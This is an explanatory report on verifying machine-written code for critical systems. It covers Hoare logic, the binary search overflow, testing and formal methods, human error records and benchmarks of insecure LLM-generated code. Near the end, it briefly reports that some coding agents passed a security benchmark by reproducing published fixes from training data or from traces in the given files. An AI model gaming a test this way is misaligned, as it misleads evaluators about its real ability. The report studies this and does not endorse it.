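# Can machine-written code be verified well enough for safety- and security-critical systems?

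## What does it mean to verify a program, and which systems are critical?

Verifying a program means checking it against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. Testing does this by running the program on chosen inputs. Formal verification does it by mathematical proof, with a computer checking every step, and the result holds for all the inputs the specification covers. These ideas date from the 1960s, when people wrote nearly all programs by hand. Machines now write a good deal of code, some of it for systems in which one fault can kill people or expose secrets.

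### Critical systems

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as with aircraft flight controls, infusion pumps, pacemakers and railway signalling. A system is security-critical if its failure lets an attacker read, alter or take over something the system should protect. Examples include cryptographic libraries and the kernel of an operating system, which is the core part that controls the hardware and every other program.

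The US standards institute NIST wrote an official definition of security-critical software after a presidential order on cybersecurity. Security Boulevard's *Executive order update NIST establishes a definition for critical software* (2021) reproduces the definition. Software is critical if it, or a component it directly depends on, runs with elevated privileges, has privileged access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data or industrial equipment, performs "a function critical to trust", or works with privileged access outside the normal trust boundaries. NIST's preliminary list of critical software includes operating systems and the software that manages identities and access.

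Whether software is critical depends more on the component than on the whole machine. Galois' *formal methods*, an introduction by a company that specialises in the field, uses the example of an airliner. A fault in the flight controls can kill passengers, whereas one in the entertainment system only annoys them, so an airline might formally verify just the flight controls.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets limits on the probability of aircraft failures according to their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The limit for failures that might kill a few people is one in ten million. The International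 Federation of Airworthiness explains that the strictest limit comes from a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps a hundred failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the goal among them gives a limit of one in a billion for each.

Such figures suit parts that wear out. A software defect causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives, and only then, so its failure rate is the rate at which that input occurs, which may be unknown. The FAA therefore describes a further layer of "development assurance" for complex software-based systems, which combines controlled process, checking and structured analysis. For security, the failure rate is the wrong measure because an attacker looks for the triggering input and supplies it deliberately.

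### Tools that write code

Machine-written code comes from three kinds of tool, which differ mainly in what a person has to give them.

A deterministic generator translates a model into code by fixed rules. For example, an engineer draws a control law as a block diagram in a tool such as Simulink, and the generator turns each block into C code. The same model and settings always give the same code, so engineers can study the generator itself and apply what they learn to its later output. A mistake in the diagram carries over into the program. Compilers, which turn source code into machine code, are also deterministic generators.

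A program synthesiser starts from a specification and searches for a program that meets it. Many synthesisers repeatedly propose a candidate and use a checker to look for an input on which it violates the specification. Any such input rules out that candidate and any others that fail on it. A successful search ends with a program that has already passed the check. But the number of candidates grows steeply with program length, so most synthesised programs are short.

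A language-model agent starts from a request in ordinary language. A neural network trained on text and code writes the program, and the software around it compiles the result, runs tests and returns any error messages to the network so it can try again. The same request can produce different programs, and nothing in the process guarantees that any of them is right. Often nobody has written a formal specification. But the agent can take its error messages from a proof checker. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that worked this way for about four days and produced a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler.

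### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

The standard notation for stating what a piece of code must do goes back to 1969, when the computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave rules for reasoning about programs from their text alone. Textbooks now write his central formula as the triple

{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of code, P is a precondition and Q is a postcondition. The triple means: if P is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The precondition is the caller's obligation and the postcondition is what the caller may rely on in return.

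Hoare supplied a rule for each basic construct. For an assignment, one takes the condition wanted afterwards and substitutes the new value into it. To have x ≤ 10 after the instruction x := x + 1, one needs x + 1 ≤ 10 before it:

{x + 1 ≤ 10} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}

Two instructions in sequence combine when the postcondition of the earlier one supplies the precondition of the later one. Loops are harder, because a proof cannot follow each pass separately when the number of passes is unknown. The solution is a loop invariant, a condition I that is true when the loop begins and that every pass preserves. If the loop repeats a body S for as long as a condition B holds, the rule reads:

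from {I and B} S {I}, conclude {I} while B do S {I and not B}

This is mathematical induction applied to a program. The rule does not cover termination, so a program that runs forever satisfies every triple. One proves termination by finding a loop variant, a whole number that decreases on each pass and never falls below zero.

### Binary search, proved and broken

Binary search looks for a value, the key, in a sorted array by examining the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the key. For an array a with n elements, numbered from 0, it goes like this:

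```
low := 0
high := n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid := (low + high) / 2      # rounded down
    if a[mid] = key:  return mid
    if a[mid] < key:  low := mid + 1
    else:             high := mid - 1
return -1
```

Binary search is easy to get wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that Jon Bentley, who wrote the textbook *Programming Pearls*, set it as an exercise for professional programmers, and about 90% of them still had bugs in their code after half an hour of testing and fixing it. A 1988 survey found correct versions in only 5 of 20 textbooks.

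The precondition is that the array is sorted: a[i] ≤ a[j] whenever i ≤ j. The postcondition has two cases. Either the result is a valid index r with a[r] = key, or the result is −1 and no element equals key. (A careful author adds that the array stays unchanged, since otherwise a program could overwrite a[0] with the key and return 0.) The invariant has three parts:

- 0 ≤ low ≤ high + 1 ≤ n
- every element before position low is smaller than key
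- every element after position high is larger than key

At the start, low is 0 and high is n − 1, so no elements lie outside the range and the invariant holds. Suppose it holds and low ≤ high. The average of two whole numbers, rounded down, lies between them, so low ≤ mid ≤ high and a[mid] is a real element. If a[mid] is smaller than key, so is every element before it, because the array is sorted, and setting low to mid + 1 preserves the invariant. If a[mid] is larger than key, setting high to mid − 1 preserves it for the same reason. If a[mid] equals key, the program returns a correct answer. If the loop ends without a match, low equals high + 1, so every position is either before low or after high and the key is not in the array. The variant is high − low + 1, the number of elements left to search, and it shrinks on every pass.

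This proof is sound for mathematical integers, but a standard 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 1,600,000,000, both valid positions in a very large array, their sum is 3,100,000,000, which does not fit. In Java the sum wraps around by 2³² (4,294,967,296) to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, but the correct midpoint is 1,550,000,000. The step "the average lies between them" therefore fails, and the program tries to read an element at a negative position. Java stops with an error, while in C the consequences are unpredictable.

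Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the bug had been there for "nine years or so", and that the version in *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had proved correct and tested, had contained it for two decades. A user had described the fault two years earlier in the Java project's bug tracker (OpenJDK, *JDK 5045582*, 2004), with a program that searches an array of 1.1 billion bytes for its last element. The first five midpoints are correct. At the sixth, low and high add up to 2,165,624,999, and the program crashes trying to read position −1,064,671,149.

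The fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which is mathematically equivalent but always stays between low and high. With the values above, it gives 1,500,000,000 + 50,000,000 = 1,550,000,000.

Bloch concluded that a program must be tested as well as proved correct. That is fair advice, though ordinary tests had also missed the bug. The more specific lesson is about the arithmetic in the proof. Hoare had already listed three ways a computer might handle overflow, including wrapping around, and required any proof that depends on one of them to state it as an assumption. Bentley also knew of the gap. Meyer's *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* quotes him asking how one would prove the program free of "word overflow".

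### What each method covers

Testing checks a program only on the inputs that somebody runs. A failed test proves the program incorrect, as Meyer points out, but a passed test leaves open whether the program works on other inputs. Running a function on every possible input does prove it correct, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains, but this is practical only for small input sets. A program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second. This is why Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs but "never" their absence.

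Memory requirements further limit what tests cover. Buchholz (2006) wrote *Big.java*, a test meant to keep the binary search bug from returning to Java. The full test needs 1.6 gigabytes of memory for an array of bytes and 13 gigabytes for an array of objects, so by default the program uses an array of 1,071 elements, on which the faulty midpoint calculation works correctly.

Fuzzing automates the choice of inputs. A short program called a fuzz harness feeds a library large numbers of generated inputs, often mutations of earlier ones that reached new parts of the code, and the fuzzer watches for crashes. This reaches odd cases that people would not think of. Fuzzing still tests only the inputs it runs, so a fuzzer that generates arrays of a few thousand elements would never trigger the overflow. It also misses wrong answers that cause no crash, unless the harness checks the answers.

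Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. Some analysers are sound for a class of errors such as overflows, which means that if they report none, none can occur on any input. However, they also raise false alarms. For example, an analyser that tracks only that low and high each lie between 0 and 2,147,483,647 rightly warns about low + high. It also wrongly warns about the repaired line, because those ranges alone allow low to be at its maximum while high − low is also large. An analyser that also tracks the relation low ≤ high can dismiss this warning. Other analysers suppress doubtful warnings to reduce false alarms, and so miss real errors. Neither kind usually establishes that a search returns the right element.

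Model checking searches all the reachable states of a finite model for one that breaks a stated property. Meyer describes it as exhaustive testing of a simplified program. For example, a model checker would find the overflow bug in binary search at once if the model used four-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7. An array of seven elements is enough to trigger the bug, because with low = 4 and high = 6 the sum wraps to −6 and the midpoint becomes −3. The search would miss the bug if the model used unbounded integers, because it covers only what the model includes. A fault found in the model may also come from the simplification, so someone has to confirm it in the real program.

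Annotation-based verifiers, such as Dafny, take a program together with its preconditions, postconditions and invariants, turn each proof step into a logical formula, and pass it to an automatic solver. A successful proof covers every input that meets the precondition. In Dasdan's tests, Dafny verified all 21 correct implementations of binary search and related routines and rejected all six deliberately faulty ones. Dafny's basic integers are unbounded, so to detect the overflow Dasdan added an assertion that the sum stays within 32 bits. That assertion fails for low + high, and the corresponding one for the repaired midpoint passes.

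These verifiers can also reject a correct program when an annotation is missing or too weak. *DAReing to reduce the annotation overheads of verified programs* (2017) uses binary search to show that developers have to supply the invariants and, in harder cases, the variant. Galeotti, Furia and colleagues say in *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014) that invariants are the harder part to write because they depend on how the code works inside. A different search algorithm would have the same postcondition but need different invariants. Their tool guessed invariants by altering the postcondition, discarded bad guesses by testing, and used a verifier to check the rest. It fully proved 25 of 28 small methods from Java's library.

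A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, accepts proofs of almost any property that can be stated in its logic, including properties far beyond what automatic solvers can prove. A person or a machine writes the proof, and a small program called the proof kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules. The proof covers every case in the theorem, but it takes much more detailed work than annotations do.

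Neither kind of proof detects an error in the specification. Galois gives the example of a reactor monitor that must react when the temperature leaves a safe range. The contract defines readings below 2200 as valid and all others as invalid. The code makes the same comparison, so a verifier can prove that it meets the contract, but a reading of −5,000 from a broken sensor would still pass as valid. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the processor behave as the logic describes, a condition Hoare stated when he introduced the method.

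## How well do people write concurrent, distributed, secure and safety-critical software?

Machine-written code mostly replaces code that people would have written, so the natural baseline for judging it is how well people write code. Their record is uneven. Professional programmers get binary search wrong, yet the Space Shuttle flew for years with almost no software faults. Quality depends on the kind of software, the language, and how much checking an organisation pays for.

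### Concurrent programs

A concurrent program does several things at once, usually by running several threads, which are sequences of instructions that share the same memory. The operating system and the processor determine how the threads' steps interleave, and the order can change between runs.

Suppose a shared counter holds 5 and two threads each add one to it. The instruction count := count + 1 looks like a single step, but the processor typically performs three: it reads the value, adds one and writes the result back. The steps can fall in this order:

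| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 5 | | 5 |
| 2 | | reads 5 | 5 |
| 3 | adds 1, gets 6 | | 5 |
| 4 | | adds 1, gets 6 | 5 |
| 5 | writes 6 | | 6 |
| 6 | | writes 6 | 6 |

Two increments have raised the counter by one, an error programmers call a lost update. The six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the correct answer of 7. But each thread's three steps take a few billionths of a second, so the threads seldom overlap, and a test can pass thousands of times before the error appears.

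The number of possible interleavings grows very fast with the number of threads and steps. Two threads of m and n steps can interleave in (m + n)! / (m! × n!) ways, which is 184,756 for two threads of 10 steps each. A third thread of 10 steps raises the number to 30! / (10!)³, or about 5.6 trillion. Trying them all at a million a second would take 64 days, and real threads run for millions of steps.

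The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If each thread takes the lock before reading the counter and releases it after writing, no update is lost. But locks can cause deadlock. For example, if thread A holds one lock while waiting for a second, and thread B holds the second while waiting for the first, neither can continue.

*The Problem with Threads* (Lee, 2006) argues that the difficulty of concurrent programming comes from threads themselves. In a sequential program, the current state and the next instruction determine the state that follows, so two pieces of code that compute the same result are interchangeable. In a multithreaded program, replacing x := x + 2 with two additions of 1 can change the program's behaviour, because another thread might read x between the additions. A programmer who wants to swap one version for the other has to know what every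 other thread might be doing. Hoare's rule for joining two instructions also fails, because another thread can run between them and falsify the condition that links them.

Lee's main example, about 20 lines of code, is an object that stores a value and notifies a list of listeners whenever the value changes. The obvious Java version works with one thread. With two threads, one can add a listener while the other is going through the list, and the program will probably crash. Putting a lock around both operations prevents the crash but allows deadlock, because a listener may wait for another lock while the object still holds its own. A more careful version copies the list under the lock and notifies the listeners after releasing it. But two threads can then set the value in one order and notify the listeners in the other, which leaves the listeners with the wrong final value.

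In 2000 Lee's own group wrote the core of Ptolemy II, a tool for modelling concurrent systems, under a process that was unusually strict for academic software. Concurrency experts reviewed the design and the code, and regression tests that executed every line ran each night on a two-processor machine. The system came into wide use, and every use exercised this code. The code deadlocked on 26 April 2004, after four years without a reported problem.

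Lee concluded from this that testing may never find all the faults in a nontrivial multithreaded program. He also predicted that multicore processors would expose so many hidden bugs that computers would become "nearly unusable". That has not happened, although nearly every computer now has several cores. Programmers avoid much of the danger by sharing little data between threads, or by leaving the sharing to databases and well-tested libraries.

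The concurrency bugs that do get through often involve only a few threads, variables and memory accesses. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs from four large programs: the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and OpenOffice. At most two threads were enough to trigger 101 of them, even though the servers run hundreds. Of the 74 bugs that were not deadlocks, 49 involved a single variable. For about 92% of all the bugs, forcing a particular order on four or fewer memory accesses reliably produced the failure.

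Nearly all the non-deadlock bugs arose because programmers wrongly assumed either that a few steps would run without interruption, as in the lost update, or that one event would always happen before another. In one Mozilla bug, a thread started a second thread and then stored a reference to it. The second thread sometimes used the reference before the first thread had stored it.

These numbers are encouraging for testing tools, which can concentrate on small groups of accesses instead of whole interleavings. But they probably make concurrency bugs look a little simpler than they are, because Lu and colleagues chose bugs that developers had reported, understood and fixed, and a fault that needs five threads is less likely to get that far. *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that 98.5% of 200 bugs from the core of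 Linux needed no more than two threads, though its sample was also biased towards well-documented cases. However, 27.5% of the bugs appeared only when a hardware interrupt arrived at the wrong moment, and 45% could not occur in the virtual machines that Linux's main automated testing service uses. The concurrency bugs had stayed in the kernel for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 for typical kernel bugs.

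### Distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that communicate by messages. It has all the ordering problems of threads, and its messages can also arrive late or not at all. One machine can crash while the others keep running, and they cannot distinguish a crash from a slow response. Designers build such systems to survive the loss of individual machines.

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) investigated the causes of 198 serious failures, randomly sampled from those users had reported in five widely used distributed systems for storing and processing data: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or lost data.

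Surprisingly few of the failures, only 20 of 198, depended on how threads interleaved within a program. In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. The original fault might be a broken disk, a lost connection or an ordinary bug, but the error-handling code turned it into an outage.

Many of these mistakes were crude. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler was empty or only wrote a log message, shut down the whole cluster in response to a minor error, or contained a note such as "TODO" in place of recovery code. A handler with one of those notes brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another case, a file-system error interrupted HBase while it was splitting a table that had grown too large, and the handler only logged the error. HBase had already removed the old part of the table from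 the index and the new parts did not exist, so the data was lost.

In another 23% of the catastrophic failures, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault. The remaining handler bugs, which caused 34% of the failures, were harder to foresee. In one, a client machine with faulty memory reported that nearly every block of data it read was corrupt. The HDFS server accepted the reports without checking the blocks and marked good data as unrecoverable for everyone.

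Yuan and colleagues could see only the errors that led to failures, not the many that handlers dealt with correctly, so their percentages do not measure how often programmers write bad handlers. They do show where testing was lacking. Three machines or fewer could reproduce 98% of all the failures, and a unit test, which exercises a small part of a program, could reproduce 77%. The hard part was guessing the right sequence of events. Most of the failures needed at least two events, such as a write followed by the start of a new machine, and the order mattered for 88% of those.

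### Security

The largest class of serious security flaws comes from a few simple mistakes with memory. C and C++ rely on the programmer to stay within the bounds of an array and to stop using memory after releasing it. A program that writes past the end of an array can overwrite neighbouring data. If a program uses memory it has released, an error called use-after-free, that memory may by then hold data chosen by an attacker. Either error can let an attacker take control of the program.

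Memory errors cause 70% of vulnerabilities as an industry norm, according to Google (2024). ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* (2025) cites Google data, from a guide by two US security agencies, in which three-quarters of the exploits found in real attacks used memory errors. These errors remain common in well-funded projects that use C++. Chrome 156, an update to Google's browser, fixed 353 vulnerabilities in October 2026. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) lists 163 memory corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs among them.

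Such flaws can last for years even under expert attention. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a bug that let an attacker who had already taken over one part of Chrome trick the browser into reading local files. The bug was more than 13 years old when a language-model agent found it.

Memory-safe languages prevent most of these errors. Java checks every array access and releases memory automatically. Rust, which is fast enough to replace C in operating systems, also checks array bounds, and its compiler rejects programs that might use released memory. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive protection against such errors.

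Android provides the best evidence of what memory-safe languages change. Google moved much of the system's new code to these languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google reported that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities was dropping too, so the share did not fall just because other flaws increased. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put the share for 2025 below 20%.

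Vander Stoep also reported that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Its roughly five million lines of Rust had produced one, or 0.2 per million, which Google fixed before release. A rate based on one event is uncertain, but even the upper end of a standard 95% interval, about 1.1 per million, is about 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. A more serious doubt is that people have had less time to search the newer Rust code, so the gap may narrow.

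Rust also deliberately lets programmers mark a block of code "unsafe" and take over responsibility for memory there, as they must when they deal directly with hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Rust's own standard library relies on them too, and *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reported that an AI scanning system at Microsoft had found several errors in the library's unsafe blocks. Some could corrupt memory even when the programmer using the library had written only safe code. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of security error, such as forgetting to check a password.

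### Safety and requirements

The most dangerous mistakes in safety-critical software often come before anyone writes code. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied the errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft. She counted 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The most common causes were gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and misunderstandings of how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

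Integration testing brings the parts together after earlier tests have already caught many simple coding errors, so it tends to find mismatches between the parts. Lutz's counts therefore cover the dangerous errors that survive until late in a careful project, but these are the errors that matter most to a crew or a mission.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues more broadly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that in nearly all serious accidents involving software, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong or incomplete. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was a brief signal from the landing legs as they unfolded high above the ground. The engineers who designed the legs expected this signal, but the software, working as its programmers intended, treated it as touchdown and shut off the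 engines.

Accident investigations support Leveson's claim for safety, but the claim holds less well for security, where ordinary coding errors do much of the damage. Heavy testing of critical software also removes coding errors more effectively than it removes wrong requirements. Bad requirements therefore predominate in accidents partly because the industry has learned to code carefully.

More careful planning at the start does not fully solve the problem. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) found that engineers keep discovering new requirements for spacecraft software after it is in operation. Some requirements become apparent only when the spacecraft meets conditions nobody had anticipated.

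### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The Space Shuttle's flight software is the usual example of how well people can do. It averaged less than 0.1 product defects per thousand lines of changed code over five years, according to AgileConnection. The project was also the first to receive the top rating on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale for how disciplined a software organisation is.

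The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes the managers' guiding idea: a team must build quality in from the start and take measurements throughout to check whether the process is working. When the team found a defect, it also looked for the weakness in the process that had let the defect through, then searched for other defects the same weakness might have caused.

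This took a great deal of time and money. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* reports that each change went through about nine months of simulator testing, then six more in a special NASA laboratory. Charles Fishman's magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) reports that a program of some 420,000 lines took about 260 people and $35 million a year, which is more than $80 per line every year for software that already worked. The formal proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, later offered a different but also expensive way to produce very reliable code.

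Late in the Shuttle programme, according to SLDinfo, only three software errors had appeared in flight in 12 years, and none had ever endangered a crew. James Orr, who had worked on the software for many years, called its quality "almost unimaginable". But Orr (2015) published an analysis of errors in the same software that had put crews' lives at risk, so that others could learn from them. It cites NASA's estimate of a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew during the first flight's ascent. The estimate for all causes was 1 in 12, so software was a small part of the danger, but the software risk was still far above the one-in-a-billion standard for airliners. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson, who wrote a history of the software, also rejected claims that it was "bug free", while praising the discipline behind it.

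The Shuttle is also a favourable case because its team worked for decades on one program, for one customer, on hardware that rarely changed. Few organisations have such stable conditions, and even this one had trouble maintaining them. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* lists morale and an unstable workforce among the project's problems, most of all between 1993 and 1998, when aerospace companies were merging.

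### Human limits, languages and process

Some of these failures come from the limits of human reasoning, and others from the tools and habits that people happen to use. The distinction matters for machine-written code because a machine can lack a human weakness and still use a bad programming language or work from an incomplete specification.

Memory errors depend mostly on the programming language. Many of the engineers who write Rust for Android also write C++ for it, so differences in skill can hardly explain why the Rust code has far fewer vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep found that the team also rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. That comparison is less conclusive, because changes of similar size can differ in difficulty.

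Empty error handlers result from poor process. Programmers know that an error needs a response, but they put off writing it, and nobody tests the handler because the error is rare. Yuan and colleagues wrote a simple static checker, Aspirator, that looks for three patterns of bad error handling. In nine widely used systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, although the developers already used other bug-finding tools. The developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these findings. Using the checker and fixing what it reported would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures in the study.

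Interleavings come closer to a true human limit. People make mistakes with them even when fixing a bug they have already located. Of the 57 Mozilla bugs that Lu and colleagues examined, 17 had at least one faulty patch. Of the 23 faulty patches, six only made the original bug rarer, five introduced new concurrency bugs and 12 introduced other kinds of bugs. Extra reviewers do not reliably help, as Ptolemy II showed. Separate programmers' errors are not independent either. In an experiment by John Knight and Leveson, separately written versions of one program often failed on the same inputs.

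Lee would still blame the notation. He points out that people cope well with a physical world in which many things happen at once, and struggle only with the peculiar form of concurrency that threads impose. He recommends building programs from parts that always behave the same way, and adding unpredictable ordering only where the task needs it. Engineers have used Lustre, a language that takes this approach, to write highly concurrent aircraft control software. Most programmers have stayed with threads, partly because threads require so little change to the languages they already know.

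Missing requirements are harder to blame on tools. A better language can force a programmer to handle every error the program can report, and a strict process can make sure somebody tests each handler. But neither would reveal that a landing leg will send a false signal as it unfolds. Someone who understands both the leg and the software has to notice the false signal, or a test has to reproduce it.

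## How often is machine-written code wrong before it is checked?

Code from current language models nearly always compiles and usually does what the user asked, but much of it is insecure. The measured share of insecure code varies several-fold with the kind of task and how testers look for flaws, so a figure means little without a description of the test.

### Veracode's repeated tests

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has tested more than 100 language models on the same 80 tasks since 2025. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the method. In each task, the model receives a short function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python with part of the body missing and a comment describing what that part should do. The model can complete the function securely or insecurely, and the request does not mention security. Veracode then runs its own static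 analyser on the result to look for one of four flaws.

One task is to fetch a user's record from a database by ID number. The insecure way is to paste the ID into the database command:

```
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id
```

If someone enters 7, the program returns user 7. If an attacker enters `7 OR 1=1`, the condition is true for every row and the program returns the whole table. The secure version sends the ID to the database as data, separately from the query. Both versions behave identically for ordinary inputs, so ordinary tests do not reveal the difference.

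In the first report, from July 2025, 55% of the results were secure. A year later the average was 56%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), although almost all the code compiled. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best score of the newly tested models, 68%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives very different rates for the four flaws:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Secure results |
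|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses a broken or risky algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | User input becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | User input becomes a script that runs in another person's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | Line breaks in user input create false entries in a log | 12% |

The 56% average is therefore weak evidence about code in general. Veracode deliberately chose tasks where it is easy to introduce a security flaw, with an equal number of tasks for each flaw. The average would have been 85% with only the cryptography and SQL tasks, and under 14% with only the other two kinds of task.

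Veracode also reports averages of 51% for models specialised for coding and 52% for general-purpose models. No mixture of those two groups can average 56%, so the overall average probably covers a different set of models. The rise from 55% to 56% is too small to be meaningful.

Veracode did not check whether the code worked, so a function that never ran the database query would count as secure. Its staff checked a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare. Veracode acknowledges that a model may have no way to tell which values come from a user, so the test may be too strict about cross-site scripting and log injection. Static analysers can also miss flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of code from GitHub Copilot, in which a widely used analyser found the targeted flaw in 18% of samples and people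 reading the code found it in 74%.

### Attacks on running programs

A more direct test is to run the generated program and attack it. If the attack reads a file that should be inaccessible, the program certainly has a flaw. A program that passes may still have flaws that nobody tried to exploit, so these tests tend to overestimate security.

*BaxBench* (2025) is a benchmark of this kind for web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Models must write 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Security experts wrote tests to check whether each application works, and exploits to attack it. The best model in the published results, OpenAI's o1, produced working code in 62% of tasks. On average, the exploits broke about half of each model's working programs.

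In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write 40 more applications of this kind, along with the tests and exploits. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the models they tried, wrote working code for 83% of the new tasks, but code that was also secure for only 36%. On the original BaxBench, the same model scored 81% and 60%.

The new tasks are somewhat harder, and the exploits are more thorough. When GPT-5 wrote new exploits for the original 28 applications, they flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure as the experts' exploits had. The flaws they found were mostly genuine. Von Arx and colleagues checked all 71 of the new security tests by hand and found one unsound. The 60% score was therefore partly due to weaker attacks.

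Most programming work adds to existing software, and the results there are worse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features of open-source projects that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired. They removed each feature from its project and had language-model agents write it again. The projects averaged 236,000 lines of code. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the features but code that also passed the security tests for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

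These tasks are unusually hard because Zhao and colleagues selected only ones that the original programmers had failed. The agent avoided the flaw in a fifth of its working solutions. Its 79% failure rate therefore doesn't show that it writes worse code than people, or that four-fifths of agents' code is vulnerable.

A newer agent did better at both, but mostly at producing working code. *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, from the security company Endor Labs, tests commercial agents on real-world tasks. In its April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for function and 24% for security in Cursor, and 62.6% and 22.4% in Codex. The software around the model thus changed the functional score by 22 points and the security score by less than two.

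Even these low security scores may overstate agents' ability to write secure code. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* reports that some agents passed by reproducing a published repair from their training data, or by finding traces of it in the files they were given. An agent cannot do either for a feature that nobody has written before.

### Human and machine code compared

Veracode gave its tasks only to models, so its results include no human rate to compare with the 56%. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared large collections of code by people and by models. The machine-written code was simpler and more repetitive, and had more high-severity vulnerabilities, unused parts and leftover debugging code. The human code had more problems of design and maintainability.

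*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Python, Java and C. Every model wrote functions about half as long as the human ones, with about half as many separate paths through the code. Some of the extra human code is surely clutter, but every check for a bad input or a failed operation adds a path, so some of the missing paths may be missing checks. Careless handling of errors caused most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues found in distributed systems.

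These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of who wrote the code from the conditions they wrote it in. People usually write a function for a project they know and revise it after others complain, while the model often has only a description. Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite earlier research in which developers using an AI assistant wrote less secure code and felt more confident about its security. The evidence does not support a single general ratio between human and machine error rates, particularly because the models change every few months.

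### Do better models remove the problem?

Better models write more secure code, but security has improved more slowly and less evenly than functionality. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven companies, covering three successive generations from each. They gave every model 119 tasks in five programming languages, each asking for a single function, and ran each task 100 times per model, which produced 380,800 programs. One test checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

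They measured the gap between function and security:

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

For OpenAI's leading models, the share of all programs that worked but had the flaw fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Every company's newest leading model produced more code that was both working and secure than its first one had, but all of the newest models still produced some working programs with the flaw.

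With Google's models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure changed little, from about 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over the same period, the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%, so a developer who used only working programs would have seen the insecure share fall from about 45% (31 of 69) to 30% (28 of 94).

Veracode's flat average and the falling gaps are easier to reconcile when the results are separated by type of flaw and by company. Half of Veracode's tasks concern cross-site scripting and log injection. Nearly every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested also failed at log injection, whatever its age. On their cross-site scripting tasks, OpenAI's leading model improved until it made no errors, while Alibaba's Qwen models almost always failed, a difference that an average over many companies hides.

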